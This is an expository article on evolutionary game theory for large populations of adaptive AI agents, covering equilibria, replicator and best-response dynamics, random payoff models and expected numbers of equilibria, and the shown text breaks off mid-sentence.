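# Equilibrium and adaptation in large populations of learning AI agents with uncertain payoffs

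## Population games and the rules by which agents adapt

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Evolutionary game theory applies it to large populations whose members adjust gradually, through copying, trial and error or inheritance, without working out the whole game beforehand. *Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) traces the field to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price formalised contests between animals. Economists later used the same mathematics for commuters and traders. The mathematics also applies to AI agents that book, trade or route requests for their users, provided that each agent gradually shifts towards whatever has worked well.

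Population game theory is used to study which equilibria a population of agents could reach and whether it reaches one. These questions are separate because a game can have an equilibrium that the population never reaches. AI agents complicate the analysis because often nobody knows the payoffs in advance, and agents that run on the same model may make errors or switch strategies at the same time.

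### The two-service game

Suppose 1,000 software agents each send their requests to one of two services, A or B, both of which slow down as they fill. When a share $x$ of the agents uses A, A answers in $1 + 5x$ seconds and B in $2 + 5(1-x)$ seconds. A is faster when both are empty, but a crowded A is slower than an empty B.

Each service is a strategy, an option the agent can choose. The payoff is what the agent gets from that option, here the negative of the delay, so a shorter wait means a higher payoff. The list of shares, $(x, 1-x)$, is the population state. A population game is a game among many agents in which each strategy's payoff depends on these shares, not on which agents use which strategy. William Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, introduces the theory with a game of the same structure, in which commuters choose between roads that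 become congested.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no single agent gains by changing its strategy alone. If both services are in use, the delays have to be equal, since otherwise somebody on the slower service would move:

$$1 + 5x = 2 + 5(1-x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = 0.6.$$

With 600 agents on A and 400 on B, everyone waits 4 seconds. An agent that moved from B to A would be the 601st there and wait 4.005 seconds. This is an internal equilibrium because all strategies are present and earn the same average payoff. Neither extreme is an equilibrium, since with everyone on A the delay is 6 seconds at A and 2 at B, and with everyone on B it is 7 seconds at B and 1 at A.

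A mixed strategy is a rule for randomising, such as "A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.4", but a population can be mixed without any agent randomising. The 600:400 split arises when 600 agents always use A and 400 always use B. In a game among 1,000 separate players, this is a pure equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which every player uses one action with certainty. If all 1,000 agents independently toss the same weighted coin, they can produce very nearly the same split on average, but the number using A then varies by about 15.

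Equilibrium also doesn't guarantee the best result for the population. The average delay is lowest with 550 agents on A, at 3.975 seconds. But A's users would then wait 3.75 seconds and B's users 4.25, so some of B's users would switch to A. The loss is trivial in this example. Sandholm cites a general bound by Roughgarden and Tardos: when delays rise linearly with use, total delay in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum.

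Some equilibria are fragile. Suppose the two options are communication standards, each worth more the more agents use it. When a share $x$ of agents uses the first standard, its payoff is $x$ and the second's is $2(1-x)$. The payoffs are equal at $x = 2/3$, so this is an internal equilibrium. But if a few agents drift to the second standard, its payoff becomes higher than the first's, and others switch until everyone uses the second.

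Maynard Smith and Price devised the evolutionarily stable strategy to exclude such points. Write $u(p,q)$ for the expected payoff to an agent that uses the mixed strategy $p$ against an opponent that uses $q$. In the form that Duong and Han (2024) give in *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices*, $p$ is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions:

- $u(p,p) \geq u(q,p)$ for every alternative $q$, which is the Nash condition;
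- if some other $q$ does equally well against $p$, so that $u(q,p) = u(p,p)$, then $u(p,q) > u(q,q)$.

Under the second condition, a rival strategy that ties with the incumbents does worse than they do when matched against itself, so it cannot spread. In Sandholm's equivalent test for population states, a tiny group with the candidate mix must earn more than the population average when it joins a population at any nearby state. The two-service equilibrium, a 60:40 split, passes this test. For example, when 500 agents use each service, the average wait is 4.0 seconds, while a small group split 60:40 would wait 3.9 seconds on average.

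### Three rules of adaptation

To predict equilibrium directly, we must assume that players understand the whole game and correctly foresee what everyone else will do. Sandholm considers this too demanding when there are many players. He instead specifies a rule for when and how agents switch strategies, which he calls a revision protocol, and works out what behavior it leads to. The agents in these models are short-sighted, responding to current conditions without forecasting.

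One such rule is copying. Now and then an agent looks at a randomly chosen peer and, if the peer is doing better, copies it with a probability proportional to the gap in payoffs. Start with 200 agents on A, where the delay is 2 seconds, and 800 on B, where it is 6. An agent on B meets a user of A with probability 0.2. Let the chance of copying in one time step be 0.1 for each second of difference, hence 0.4. On average $800 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 64$ agents then move to A. For any number of strategies, this kind of copying yields the replicator dynamics,

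$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,\big(F_i(x) - \bar{F}(x)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of strategy $i$, the dot marks its rate of change, $F_i$ is its payoff and $\bar{F}$ is the population's average payoff. A strategy's share grows in proportion to its payoff advantage over the average. For the two services the equation becomes $\dot{x} = x(1-x)(6-10x)$, and steps of 0.1 time units give these numbers:

| Step | Agents on A | Delay at A (s) | Delay at B (s) | Agents who join A next |
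|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 64 |
| 1 | 264 | 2.32 | 5.68 | 65 |
| 2 | 329 | 2.65 | 5.35 | 60 |
| 3 | 389 | 2.95 | 5.05 | 50 |
| 4 | 439 | 3.20 | 4.80 | 40 |
| 5 | 479 | 3.39 | 4.61 | 30 |
| 10 | 571 | 3.85 | 4.15 | 7 |

The movement slows as the delays converge, and the population gradually approaches 600. The people who deploy AI agents could drive this process by adopting set-ups that they see getting quicker results for others. But nobody can copy a strategy that nobody uses, so if all 1,000 agents start on B, they stay there, at 7 seconds each, even though A is empty. The replicator dynamics therefore have resting points that are not Nash equilibria. Sandholm notes that a population that starts with every strategy in use never converges to one of these non-Nash resting points.

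Best-response dynamics drop the copying. Agents in turn switch to the action that pays best against the others' current actions. In a large population whose members revise at a steady rate, the state heads straight for the current best option:

$$\dot{x} = b(x) - x,$$

where $b(x)$ is the state in which everyone uses the best response to $x$. From 200 agents on A, the best response is A until the 600th agent arrives, and there the movement stops. If each agent revises once per unit of time on average, the trip takes about 0.69 units.

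An AI agent could follow this rule within its context, the text available to a language model as it works, by reading the current delays and picking the faster service. This requires no further training. The agent needs more information than a copier does, because it must know the payoff of every option, including the unused ones. A tiny change in the payoffs can also change its choice.

Softmax learning is more gradual. Each learner keeps a score $Q_i$ for every strategy, which rises with the payoff and fades at a rate $\alpha$, so that $\dot{Q}_i = F_i - \alpha Q_i$. It then picks strategy $i$ with probability

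$$x_i = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours better-scoring actions. If many learners hold the same scores and draw independently, $x_i$ is also very nearly the share of the population on strategy $i$. Substituting the first equation into the second, and measuring time in units of $1/\beta$, gives

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\Big[F_i - \bar{F} - \lambda\Big(\ln x_i - \sum_k x_k \ln x_k\Big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

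The memory loss $\lambda$ is the rate of forgetting divided by the strength of preference for better scores. At $\lambda = 0$ the last term vanishes and leaves the replicator dynamics, so the equation that describes imitation in a population also describes a learner that never forgets. *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations* (2018) presents the same link in engineering terms, with a device that accumulates payoffs and feeds them into a softmax choice.

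When $\lambda$ is positive, the extra term favors rare strategies over common ones. At a resting point where every strategy is in use, the shares are then proportional to $e^{F_i/\lambda}$, as in Sandholm's logit rule, under which agents best-respond to payoffs they perceive with random error. The two-service population settles with 555 agents on A at $\lambda = 2$ and 520 at $\lambda = 10$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the number approaches 600.

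Retraining could have roughly this effect. Fine-tuning an agent on records of choices that earned high payoffs makes those choices more probable but not certain, and records dropped from the training data lose their influence. All three pairings of rule and mechanism are conjectures, and a real population of AI agents may well mix them. Sandholm sorts rules into families with this kind of uncertainty about the exact rule in mind. If similar rules produce similar aggregate behaviour, knowing the family may be enough.

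### Shared and opposed interests

Whether a population reaches equilibrium depends on both the game and the rule by which agents adapt. The easiest case is a potential game, in which each strategy's payoff is the slope of a single function $f$ of the population state with respect to that strategy's share, $\partial f/\partial x_i = F_i$. When a few agents move from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$, $f$ changes in proportion to $F_j - F_i$, so every switch to a strategy with a higher payoff raises $f$. If agents make only such switches, the population cannot cycle.

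Common-interest games, in which two agents that meet always receive the same payoff, are the simplest example. In these games $f$ is half the average payoff, so adaptation also raises the average payoff.

The two-service game is a potential game too, which may look odd, given that the agents are in each other's way. What the definition requires is a symmetry: an extra user of strategy $j$ must affect the payoff of strategy $i$ exactly as much as an extra user of $i$ affects the payoff of $j$. An extra user of A does nothing to the delay at B, or the other way round, so both effects are zero. Adding up the delays at each service as it fills gives

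$$f(x) = -\int_0^x (1+5z)\,dz - \int_0^{1-x}(2+5z)\,dz = -2.7 - 5(x-0.6)^2.$$

The function $f$ peaks at the equilibrium, with 600 agents on A, while the average delay is lowest with 550. The agents therefore increase $f$ as they adapt, but this does not always improve their average welfare. Sandholm shows that $f$ rises under any smooth dynamics in which strategies' growth rates correlate positively with their payoffs, and he extends the result to best response. Softmax learning instead increases the sum of $f$ and a term that is larger when agents are spread more evenly over the strategies.

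At the opposite pole are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Take rock-paper-scissors with $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a defeat, and match the agents of a population at random to play it. The only Nash equilibrium has a third of the population on each strategy. No potential function exists. Instead, under the replicator dynamics, the quantity

$$H(x) = \sum_i x_i^* \ln\frac{x_i^*}{x_i},$$

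a measure of how far the state $x$ lies from the equilibrium $x^*$, stays constant. A population that starts off the equilibrium with all three strategies in use circles it for ever and gets no closer. Under best-response dynamics the same population spirals in to equal thirds, and Sandholm's logit rule takes it there as well. So the equilibrium of a zero-sum game does not tell us what the population will do until we know the rule. Most games lie somewhere between the two poles, including most of those whose payoffs theorists draw at random.

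### Why a large population follows a smooth equation

A population consists of discrete agents who switch strategies at random times, but the equations above treat it as continuous. Han notes that, strictly speaking, finite populations require stochastic methods. The equations are still useful because independent random events average out.

In the first step of the copying example, each of the 800 agents on B had a 0.08 chance of moving, so the expected number of movers was 64. If the agents decide independently, the typical deviation is about 8 agents, less than 1% of the population. With a million agents, the expected number is 64,000 and the typical deviation is about 240, or 0.02% of the population. As the number of agents $N$ grows, the random variation in the shares shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the expected change stays the same size.

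Sandholm credits Kurtz with the general theorem. Fix a stretch of time and a margin of error: as $N$ grows, the probability that the population stays within that margin of the equation's solution throughout tends to one. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, add a rate. For a large enough population, the probability that any share strays by $\varepsilon$ or more before time $T$ is at most

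$$2m\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 c N},$$

where $m$ is the number of shares that can vary freely (one, in the two-service game) and $c$ is a positive constant that does not depend on $N$. In their proof $c$ falls steeply as $T$ lengthens, so the guarantee is much weaker over long periods. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) has a convergence theorem of the same type for games in which each agent also has a changing state of its own. Best-response dynamics fall just outside Benaïm and Weibull's theorem because the best option can change abruptly, but Sandholm points to later versions that cover them.

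Given unlimited time, a finite population can behave in ways that its equation rules out. Benaïm and Weibull consider noisy imitation, in which an agent on any strategy has some chance of switching to another agent's strategy, even a worse one. Such a population eventually ends up with everyone on a single strategy and stays there, because no one is left using a different strategy to copy. In the two-service game, all 1,000 agents would end up on one service, although the replicator equation leads to a 600:400 split. However, the time that the population first spends near a stable equilibrium grows exponentially with $N$, and Benaïm and Weibull suggest that for large populations the eventual departure may hardly matter in practice.

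The averaging argument needs several things to be true of the population, and with AI agents none of them is automatic.

- There are many agents and each is small. If one company steered 300 of the 1,000 agents as a block, a single decision could shift the state by 0.3.
- The chance events are independent. Sandholm gives each agent its own random alarm clock, which prompts it to reconsider, and its own random draw when it does. Noise that hits many agents at once does not cancel, however large the population.
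- Agents change strategy one at a time. Benaïm and Weibull let exactly one agent revise at each moment, and they find that independent random clocks serve equally well. Suppose instead that all 1,000 agents read the same delays at the same instant and all go to the faster service. From 200 on A they all pile into A, where they wait 6 seconds while B would take 2. Next they all pile into B and wait 7 seconds while A would take 1, and so on without end, in a game where one-at-a-time switching goes straight to equilibrium.
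- The game stays fixed. Payoffs and switching probabilities may depend on the population state but not on the date, which excludes a service that adds servers halfway through. The agents need not know the payoffs, as long as the payoffs hold still while the agents learn.

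## Random games as a model of unknown payoffs

The predictions for the two-service game depended on the delay at each service when it is empty and on how fast each delay rises with use. A company that deploys 1,000 agents may know none of these four numbers. "Uncertain payoffs" can mean several things, and the prediction depends on which meaning applies.

### Fixed, fluctuating and privately known payoffs

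Suppose an empty A answers in either 1 second or 3 seconds, with equal probability, and the other numbers stay the same.

If the figure is fixed and only the analyst doesn't know it, the agents still experience the real delays and adapt to them. The population settles with 600 agents on A if the figure is 1, and with 400 if it is 3. The analyst should expect one of these two outcomes, not their average of 500.

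If the figure instead changes at random every round, agents that adapt slowly respond to its average of 2 seconds, and about 500 of them end up on A.

In a third case, the figure changes every round and some agents learn it before they choose. Suppose 100 agents learn it and the other 900 split evenly between the services. The 100 all pick A in fast rounds, giving it 550 users, and B in slow rounds, leaving A with 450. This is an equilibrium because the informed agents always take the faster service and the uninformed agents wait 4.5 seconds on average at either one.

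The literature does not always distinguish these cases. Duong and Han list fluctuating environments, behavioural errors and incomplete information as sources of uncertainty, and introduce random payoffs as values that can differ at every encounter. But the equilibrium counts in their survey come from a single draw of the payoffs, which defines one ordinary game. They also use a single draw for the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, where they add noise to the standard payoffs but keep their order. They describe this as a fluctuating environment, but the calculation suits an analyst who knows the rough form of a fixed game but not its exact payoffs.

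The distinction also matters for explaining why agents do badly. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a large random game in which agents fail to learn collectively optimal strategies even though the environment is static, so fluctuating payoffs cannot be the cause of their failure.

### Random games and generic properties

To build a random game, a theorist draws all the payoffs once from a probability distribution and then keeps them fixed while the agents learn. With two players and $N$ actions each, there are $N^2$ outcomes and $2N^2$ payoffs to draw. Because the payoffs stay fixed after the draw, any probability in the results refers to the choice of game. If a quarter of random games have some property, that is the fraction of games with the property, not the fraction of time that a population playing one of them has it.

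*Existence of Multilateral Nash equilibria for families of games* (2026) calls a property generic if it holds for all payoffs except a set whose closure has measure zero, so the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible payoffs. It credits Wilson (1971) with proving that a generic finite game has an odd number of Nash equilibria, and Harsanyi (1973) with proving that the number is finite.

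There are exceptions. Suppose two agents each choose between two message formats, and both earn 1 if they both choose the first format and 0 otherwise. This game has exactly two equilibria, one where both use the first format and one where both use the second. The second is an equilibrium because neither agent gains by switching alone, but it depends on ties between the zero payoffs. If we break those ties with tiny random changes, the game has either one equilibrium or three.

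Neither having a pure equilibrium nor lacking one is a generic property of games, as Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) point out in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions. If one wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ, there is no pure equilibrium, and small changes to the payoffs do not create one. If both want to match, there are two pure equilibria, and small changes do not remove them. Games with and without pure equilibria therefore each take up a positive volume of the space of possible payoffs.

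A theorist has to choose a payoff distribution to say how common pure equilibria are. When two players have two actions each and all payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, 7/8 of games have at least one pure equilibrium. The share rises to 100% if the players always receive the same payoff and falls to 2/3 if the game is zero-sum. No such choice is necessary for a generic property, which holds with probability one under any distribution that has a density.

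A theorem about almost all games might fail for every zero-sum game, because zero-sum games require exact equalities between payoffs and so form a measure-zero subset of all games. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) notes that conditions for general games do not necessarily extend to zero-sum games. The same problem arises for common-interest games and for the symmetric games that a population plays when its members meet in pairs, so theorists need a separate proof for each family.

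### May's question about ecosystems

The habit of studying complicated systems through random examples owes much to the ecologist Robert May, who asked in 1972 whether a large ecosystem would be stable. He considered $S$ species at an equilibrium. After a small disturbance, each species would return to its old level at rate $d$ if the others had no effect on it. May then supposed that any two species interact with probability $C$, and drew the strengths of the interactions at random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A small disturbance $y$ changes according to

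$$\dot{y} = (B - d\,I)\,y,$$

where $B$ is the table of random interactions and $I$ is the identity matrix. About $SC$ other species push on each species. The pushes have random signs and partly cancel, so their combined effect grows like the square root of their number. Jacquet et al. (2016) restate the resulting criterion: the system can be stable only if

$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < d.$$

With $\sigma = 0.2$, $C = 0.25$ and $d = 1$, the threshold is 100 species. With 50 species, the left-hand side is 0.71 and the ecosystem very probably recovers from a disturbance. With 200 species, it is 1.41 and the ecosystem very probably does not recover. The change at the threshold is sharper in larger systems.

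May thus replaced thousands of unknown coefficients with a few summary numbers, and game theorists have borrowed the method. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated games between two players with 50 moves each, so each game had 5,000 payoffs. Nobody could examine every combination of 5,000 numbers, and Chan and Galla (2026) remark in *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick game* that doing so for such systems would not provide much insight anyway. *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* likewise describes a game through a few parameters of the payoff distribution. May assumed an equilibrium and asked whether it was stable, but game theorists also have to find out how many equilibria there are and whether agents ever get near one.

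### Gaussian payoffs and "typical" games

Most of the work on learning draws payoffs from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. The usual justification is maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution $p$,

$$h = -\int p(u)\ln p(u)\,du,$$

measures how spread out it is, and the idea is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what we know, so as to assume as little as possible beyond that. If we fix only the mean and the variance, the maximum occurs where $\ln p(u)$ is a quadratic function of $u$, which is a Gaussian. At a variance of 1 its entropy is 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a uniform distribution.

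Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, also fix the correlation $\Gamma$ between the two players' payoffs in each outcome. The result is a two-dimensional Gaussian, which is easy to simulate. For each outcome, draw two independent numbers $u$ and $w$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, pay $u$ to the first player, and pay the second

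$$v = \Gamma u + \sqrt{1-\Gamma^2}\,w.$$

At $\Gamma = -1$ this gives $v = -u$, a zero-sum game, and at $\Gamma = 1$ the payoffs are equal.

The argument depends on which facts the theorist holds fixed. For example, a theorist who fixes only the mean delay and the fact that delays cannot be negative would get an exponential distribution. For some questions, the choice of distribution makes no difference. Pure equilibria depend only on the ranking of payoffs, so Mimun and colleagues can use a uniform distribution without loss of generality. In *Dominance Solvability in Random Games*, Alon, Rudov and Yariv (2021) draw the rankings directly instead of drawing payoffs.

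Learning rules such as softmax also respond to the size of payoffs. This may not matter much in a large game, because an action's expected payoff is a weighted sum of many random draws, and such sums are close to Gaussian for most distributions. But the approximation is poor if the opponent mostly plays a few actions, or if rare payoffs are enormous.

A "typical" property, then, holds with high probability under the chosen distribution, usually as the game becomes large. Alon and colleagues, for example, study how often random games are dominance solvable, meaning that the players can reach a single outcome by repeatedly deleting actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other player does. When one player has two actions and the other has $n$, the probability that a random game is dominance solvable is 0.75 at $n=2$, 0.35 at $n=10$ and 0.11 at $n=100$. When both players have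 the same number of actions, the probability is already below 0.05 with seven each. So a typical large game is not dominance solvable, although many games economists study are.

Which games are typical depends on the payoff distribution. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) surveys work on independent, symmetric, zero-sum, common-interest and correlated payoffs, each of which defines a different population of games.

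### Four things called correlation

"Correlated" needs the same care as "uncertain", because it can refer to at least four different things when many AI agents interact.

| What varies together | When chance decides it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One strategy's payoff advantage in different group compositions (within-strategy correlation, $r$) | Once, with the game | A coding tool beats its rival in teams where one other member uses it. If it is simply the better tool, it probably also wins where three others do. |
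| Different players' payoffs in the same outcome (competition parameter, $\Gamma$) | Once, with the game | A buyer's agent and a seller's agent agree on a price, and what one gains the other loses. Two agents that split a bonus gain or lose together. |
| Shocks to different agents' payoffs (shared shocks) | Every round | An outage at A delays all 600 of its users at once. A fault in one agent's own connection delays only that agent. |
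| Different agents' information and decisions | Every time they choose | 300 agents built on one model misread the same status page and all move to B. Agents built on different models might have made different mistakes. |

Evidence that deployed agents reason alike is not evidence that their payoffs are positively correlated. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposed interests even if they run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

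With two players, the competition parameter $\Gamma$ is the correlation between their payoffs. In larger games, $\Gamma$ rescales this correlation, because many players cannot all have strongly opposed payoffs. For example, if the payoffs of 11 players always sum to zero and every pair is equally correlated, the correlation within each pair is only −0.1, which corresponds to $\Gamma = -1$.

Fixing $\Gamma$ does not determine the payoff distribution. Mimun and colleagues start with independent payoffs and then, in each outcome, give the second player the first player's payoff with probability $p$. The correlation is $p$, but the two payoffs are identical in some outcomes and unrelated in the rest. In the Gaussian version with the same correlation, the two payoffs are somewhat similar in every outcome.

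### Do random games tell us anything about real ones?

People design markets, auctions and network protocols rather than drawing their payoffs from a normal distribution. Mimun and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what probability measure on games would be natural. Real payoffs also have patterns that independent draws lack. If two sellers choose among 50 prices, raising a price by one cent usually changes profits very little, whereas in a random game the payoffs of neighbouring prices are independent.

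Galla and Farmer argue that one can still predict how learning will go in a particular game, because its payoff matrix is "a possible draw from an ensemble of random games". They propose estimating $\Gamma$ and the learning parameters, then finding the game's position on a stability diagram. But a possible draw need not be typical. For example, shuffling can produce a pack sorted by suit, but the statistics of shuffled packs are of little use in describing that pack.

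One could test how much this matters for the two sellers by randomly reassigning the pairs of payoffs in their game among the outcomes. This preserves the mean, the variance and $\Gamma$ but destroys the resemblance between payoffs at neighbouring prices. If agents settle in the original game but not in the shuffled ones, $\Gamma$ was not enough to predict their behaviour.

Pangallo and colleagues more modestly treat random games as a null model, a baseline with no special structure against which to compare real games. They point out that many real ecosystems have lasted a long time, which suggests that they are stable, unlike May's random ones. Ecologists have spent decades trying to find out why. Similarly, if real games resemble random ones, players will often fail to reach equilibrium in complicated, competitive games, and if real games differ from random ones, researchers should explain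 how.

This defence seems right, but it is weaker for games than for ecosystems. Ecologists had independent evidence that real ecosystems were stable, so they knew there was a discrepancy to explain. Pangallo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance whether real games are stable. Without measurements of real games, their argument is compatible with either answer.

The ecological work also shows that structure does not always promote stability. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* proves that predator-prey networks can be arbitrarily large and still be stable, provided that each predator is tightly coupled to its prey. But imposing a realistic food-web structure makes stability less likely. So even if we knew that real games were far from random, we could not conclude that agents settle down in them.

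Evidence from real games also suggests that payoffs are not independent random draws. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examines nine real games and finds the same geometry in all of them, which would be very unlikely if their payoffs were drawn independently. But it also proves that a broad class of such games contains long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. People or programs play these games competitively, so the findings may not apply well to traffic or procurement.

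The games that researchers choose to study are not a fair sample of real interactions either. Dominance solvability is rare among random games, which Alon and colleagues take as a sign of how special many of the games in the literature are. Some experimentalists advocate testing theories on randomly chosen games, which prevents researchers from favouring games that suit a theory.

An analyst who cannot measure the payoffs can check whether a result still holds under a different payoff distribution. Alon and colleagues find that dominance solvability is rare, and they obtain qualitatively the same result for several other commonly studied classes of games. Convergence under best-response dynamics is more sensitive to the distribution. In the model of Mimun and colleagues, as the number of actions grows, the probability that two players reach a pure equilibrium tends to zero if their payoffs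 are independent, but to one if $p$ has any fixed positive value. An analyst who assumed independence for two agents whose interests overlap slightly could therefore get the wrong answer for almost every large game.

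## How many equilibria a random game has, with independent and with correlated payoffs

An analyst can work out how many equilibria to expect in a game from the distribution of its payoffs alone. Correlation between payoffs can raise or lower this number, depending on which payoffs are correlated.

### Pure equilibria with independent payoffs

Suppose two agents each choose among $N$ actions, and all $2N^2$ payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. An outcome is a pure equilibrium if the first agent's payoff there is the highest of the $N$ it could get against the second agent's action, and vice versa. Each condition holds with probability $1/N$, and the two are independent. Since there are $N^2$ outcomes, the expected number of pure equilibria is

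$$N^2 \times \frac{1}{N} \times \frac{1}{N} = 1.$$

The same cancellation works for any number of players and actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 possible outcomes, each of which is an equilibrium with probability 1/1,024.

The actual number varies from game to game. With two actions each, a game has no pure equilibrium with probability 1/8, one with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/8. As $N$ grows, there are more outcomes but each is less likely to be an equilibrium, and outcomes that share no action qualify independently. The number of such rare events approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

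$$\Pr(k \text{ pure equilibria}) \to \frac{e^{-1}}{k!}.$$

So about 37% of large games have no pure equilibrium, 37% have one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more. Games with no pure equilibrium still have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as Nash proved for all finite games.

*Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) reviews the history of these results. In 1968, Goldberg and coauthors showed that the probability of at least one pure equilibrium in a two-player game tends to $1 - 1/e$ as the number of actions grows. Dresher extended this to any fixed number of players in 1970. Powers showed in 1990 that the number of pure equilibria has a Poisson distribution in the limit, and Stanford derived the exact distribution for games of finite size in 1995. When two players have 10 actions each, the probability of no pure equilibrium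 is 33%.

*Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) notes that the Poisson limit also holds when the number of players grows instead of the number of actions. For 1,000 agents with two actions each, a random game has $2^{1000}$ outcomes and typically zero, one or two pure equilibria. The two-service game has the same number of outcomes but more than $10^{290}$ pure equilibria, because every way of putting 600 agents on A and the other 400 on B is an equilibrium. Its delays depend only on how many agents use each service, whereas a fully random game draws new payoffs for every combination of the agents' individual choices. Independent payoffs are therefore a poor model of a population of interchangeable agents.

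Ties matter too. Amiet and colleagues study games in which each player has two actions and two independent payoffs are equal with probability $\alpha$. A player has no reason to switch if its current payoff is higher than the alternative or equal to it, which has probability $(1+\alpha)/2$. With $n$ players, the expected number of pure equilibria is therefore

$$2^n \left(\frac{1+\alpha}{2}\right)^n = (1+\alpha)^n.$$

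If every payoff is either $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, as when a task either fails or succeeds, then $\alpha = 0.5$ and a 15-player game has 438 pure equilibria on average. Even at $\alpha = 0.01$, a 1,000-player game has about 21,000 on average. Hardly any of these are strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by switching. The expected number of strict equilibria is $(1-\alpha)^n$, or about 0.00004 for the 1,000-player game.

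### Internal equilibria of a population that meets in groups

Now suppose a large population of coding agents work in randomly formed teams of $d$, and each agent uses one of two tools, A or B. Let $a_k$ be the payoff of an A-user when $k$ of its $d-1$ teammates use A, and $b_k$ the payoff of a B-user with the same teammates. The difference $\beta_k = a_k - b_k$ is A's advantage over B with those teammates.

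If a share $x$ of the population uses A, the number of A-users among an agent's teammates follows a binomial distribution. A's average advantage is then

$$g(x) = \beta_0 (1-x)^{d-1} + \dots + \binom{d-1}{k}\beta_k\, x^k (1-x)^{d-1-k} + \dots + \beta_{d-1}\, x^{d-1}.$$

At an internal equilibrium both tools earn the same, so $g(x) = 0$. Dividing by $(1-x)^{d-1}$ and writing $y = x/(1-x)$ for the ratio of A-users to B-users gives

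$$\beta_0 + (d-1)\beta_1\, y + \dots + \binom{d-1}{k}\beta_k\, y^k + \dots + \beta_{d-1}\, y^{d-1} = 0.$$

Each positive root $y$ corresponds to one internal equilibrium, $x = y/(1+y)$. The polynomial has degree $d-1$, so the game has at most $d-1$ internal equilibria.

For pairs, the equation is $\beta_0 + \beta_1 y = 0$. Its root is positive when $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ have opposite signs, which happens in half of all games if the advantages are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The expected number of positive roots is therefore 1/2.

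For teams of three, the equation is $\beta_0 + 2\beta_1 y + \beta_2 y^2 = 0$. It has exactly one positive root if $\beta_0$ and $\beta_2$ have opposite signs, and either two or none if they have the same sign. With Gaussian payoffs, 50% of games have one equilibrium and about 13% have two, for an average of 0.77 per game.

This direct approach fails for larger teams because polynomials of degree five or more have no general solution formula. Duong and Han (2014), in *On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game*, instead compute the average number of roots, using a theorem by Edelman and Kostlan that has a geometric explanation. The random advantages $\beta_0, \dots, \beta_{d-1}$ form one vector, and the terms $\binom{d-1}{k} y^k$ form another. The roots are the values of $y$ at which the two vectors are perpendicular. As $y$ runs from zero to infinity,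 the direction of the second vector traces a curve on a sphere. If the curve has length $L$, the plane perpendicular to a random Gaussian vector crosses it $L/\pi$ times on average.

For pairs, the second vector is $(1, y)$, which turns through a quarter of a circle. So $L = \pi/2$ and the average is again 1/2. For any $d$, the formula is

$$E(d) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\infty \sqrt{\frac{\partial^2}{\partial u\,\partial w} \ln H(u,w)\Big|_{u=w=t}}\; dt, \qquad H(u,w) = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{k}^2 u^k w^k.$$

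Duong, Tran and Han (2018), in *On the expected number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games*, approximate the integral for large $d$ by

$$E(d) \approx \frac{\sqrt{2d-1}}{2}.$$

At $d = 100$ this gives 7.05, a little above the 6.7 from the exact integral. The average $E(d)$ is far below the maximum of 99. The probability $p_m$ that a game has exactly $m$ internal equilibria is at most $E(d)/m$, so a random game with teams of 100 reaches the maximum with probability at most 7%. This bound falls towards zero as teams grow.

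These results assume that teammates are interchangeable. If each member has a distinct role, such as writing or reviewing code, the payoff can also depend on which teammate uses which tool. For such games with Gaussian payoffs, Duong and Han's 2024 survey gives the expected number of equilibria as exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d-1}$, or about 5 at $d = 100$. The number is nearly the same for any independent payoffs with mean 0 and variance 1, provided that extreme values are not too common. For interchangeable teammates, the survey has only numerical evidence that the payoff distribution doesn't matter.

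### Stable equilibria and mixes of many strategies

On average, half of the internal equilibria are stable. This is because reversing the sign of every $\beta_k$ gives an equally likely game with the same internal equilibria, but A now gains users wherever it used to lose them, so stable equilibria become unstable and vice versa.

For pairs, a quarter of games therefore have a stable internal equilibrium. In these games each tool does better when it is rare, as with the two services. Another quarter have an unstable internal equilibrium, as with the choice between communication standards. In the remaining half, one tool is always better. For teams of 100 with independent payoffs, the expected number of stable internal equilibria is about 3.4.

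With two strategies, every internal equilibrium contains both of them. If there are $n$ strategies and agents meet in pairs, it becomes very unlikely that all of them can coexist in equilibrium. Let $A$ be the table of payoffs, and find the numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that solve

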